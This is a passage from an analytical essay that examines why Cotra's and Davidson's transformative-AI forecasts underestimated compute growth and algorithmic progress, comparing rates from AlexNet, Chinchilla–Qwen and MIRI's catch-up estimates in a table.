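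Davidson's model did less well on the total amount of compute, according to Crox's figures. Its original settings imply that the compute for the largest training run would grow about 1.9-fold a year. The actual figure was 3.6 according to the review, and four to five according to Crox. Even with the lower figure, the model's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.9 a year for compute and 2.3 for algorithms, so compute accounted for more than two-fifths of the error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the compute error seems to come from failing to foresee how many chips developers would use and for how long, which is unrelated to the worth of a FLOP.

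The review also says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast "very close". By the formula, raising the algorithmic factor from 1.3 to 3.0 lifts total annual growth from 2.5-fold to 5.8-fold, so the twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years instead of 30, and the date moves from about 2050 to 2036. That is much closer to 2030, the date Alexander says matches current expectations, but still several years later.

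He takes that date from Crox's update and credits it to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those figures alone moved Davidson's date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox moved it the rest of the way by cutting the requirement 5,000-fold, based on his guess that AI in 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox admits that this share is highly uncertain and that 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially. The new date is therefore weak evidence that Cotra's or Davidson's requirement was right.

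Part of the algorithmic error was a problem of units. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. The factor of 44 is a measured conversion between 2012 FLOPs and 2019 FLOPs, but only for matching AlexNet. Astral Codex Ten says later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy one.

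Cotra then lowered the rate from 1.7 to about 1.3 to be more cautious. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system, which nobody has built, and that such a system might need progress on several problems at once. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the algorithmic error was a conversion error, caused by using a factor measured on the wrong task. The rest came from the adjustment, a misjudgement about the future that a better unit wouldn't have prevented. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends.

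Later estimates also depend on what researchers measure. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares two language models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 after 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP of training, and Qwen-14B scored 66.3% in September 2023 after 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute therefore fell 2.3-fold in 18 months, or about 1.7-fold a year, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

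*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports far higher rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match a given capability falls after some model has reached it. One analysis of the data gives a 60-fold reduction a year and another gives 16-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

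The last column of the table applies each rate to the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast, assuming that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Measure of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3-fold | 18 |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 |
| Matching Chinchilla on MMLU, 2022–2023 | 1.7-fold | 15 |
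| Epoch AI's figure in the review | 3.0-fold | 12 |
| Catch-up progress, lower estimate | 16-fold | 7 |
| Catch-up progress, higher estimate | 60-fold | 5 |

The catch-up rates don't belong in this calculation because they start from the first model to reach a given capability level, however wastefully its developer trained it. A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the results depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily improve on them. Applying the 60-fold rate from 2020 would have led someone to expect developers to cross all twelve orders of magnitude by 2025. The rate may still be useful for predicting how soon a smaller company can copy a leading model, but a forecast of the first transformative system depends on how fast the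 most efficient methods improve.
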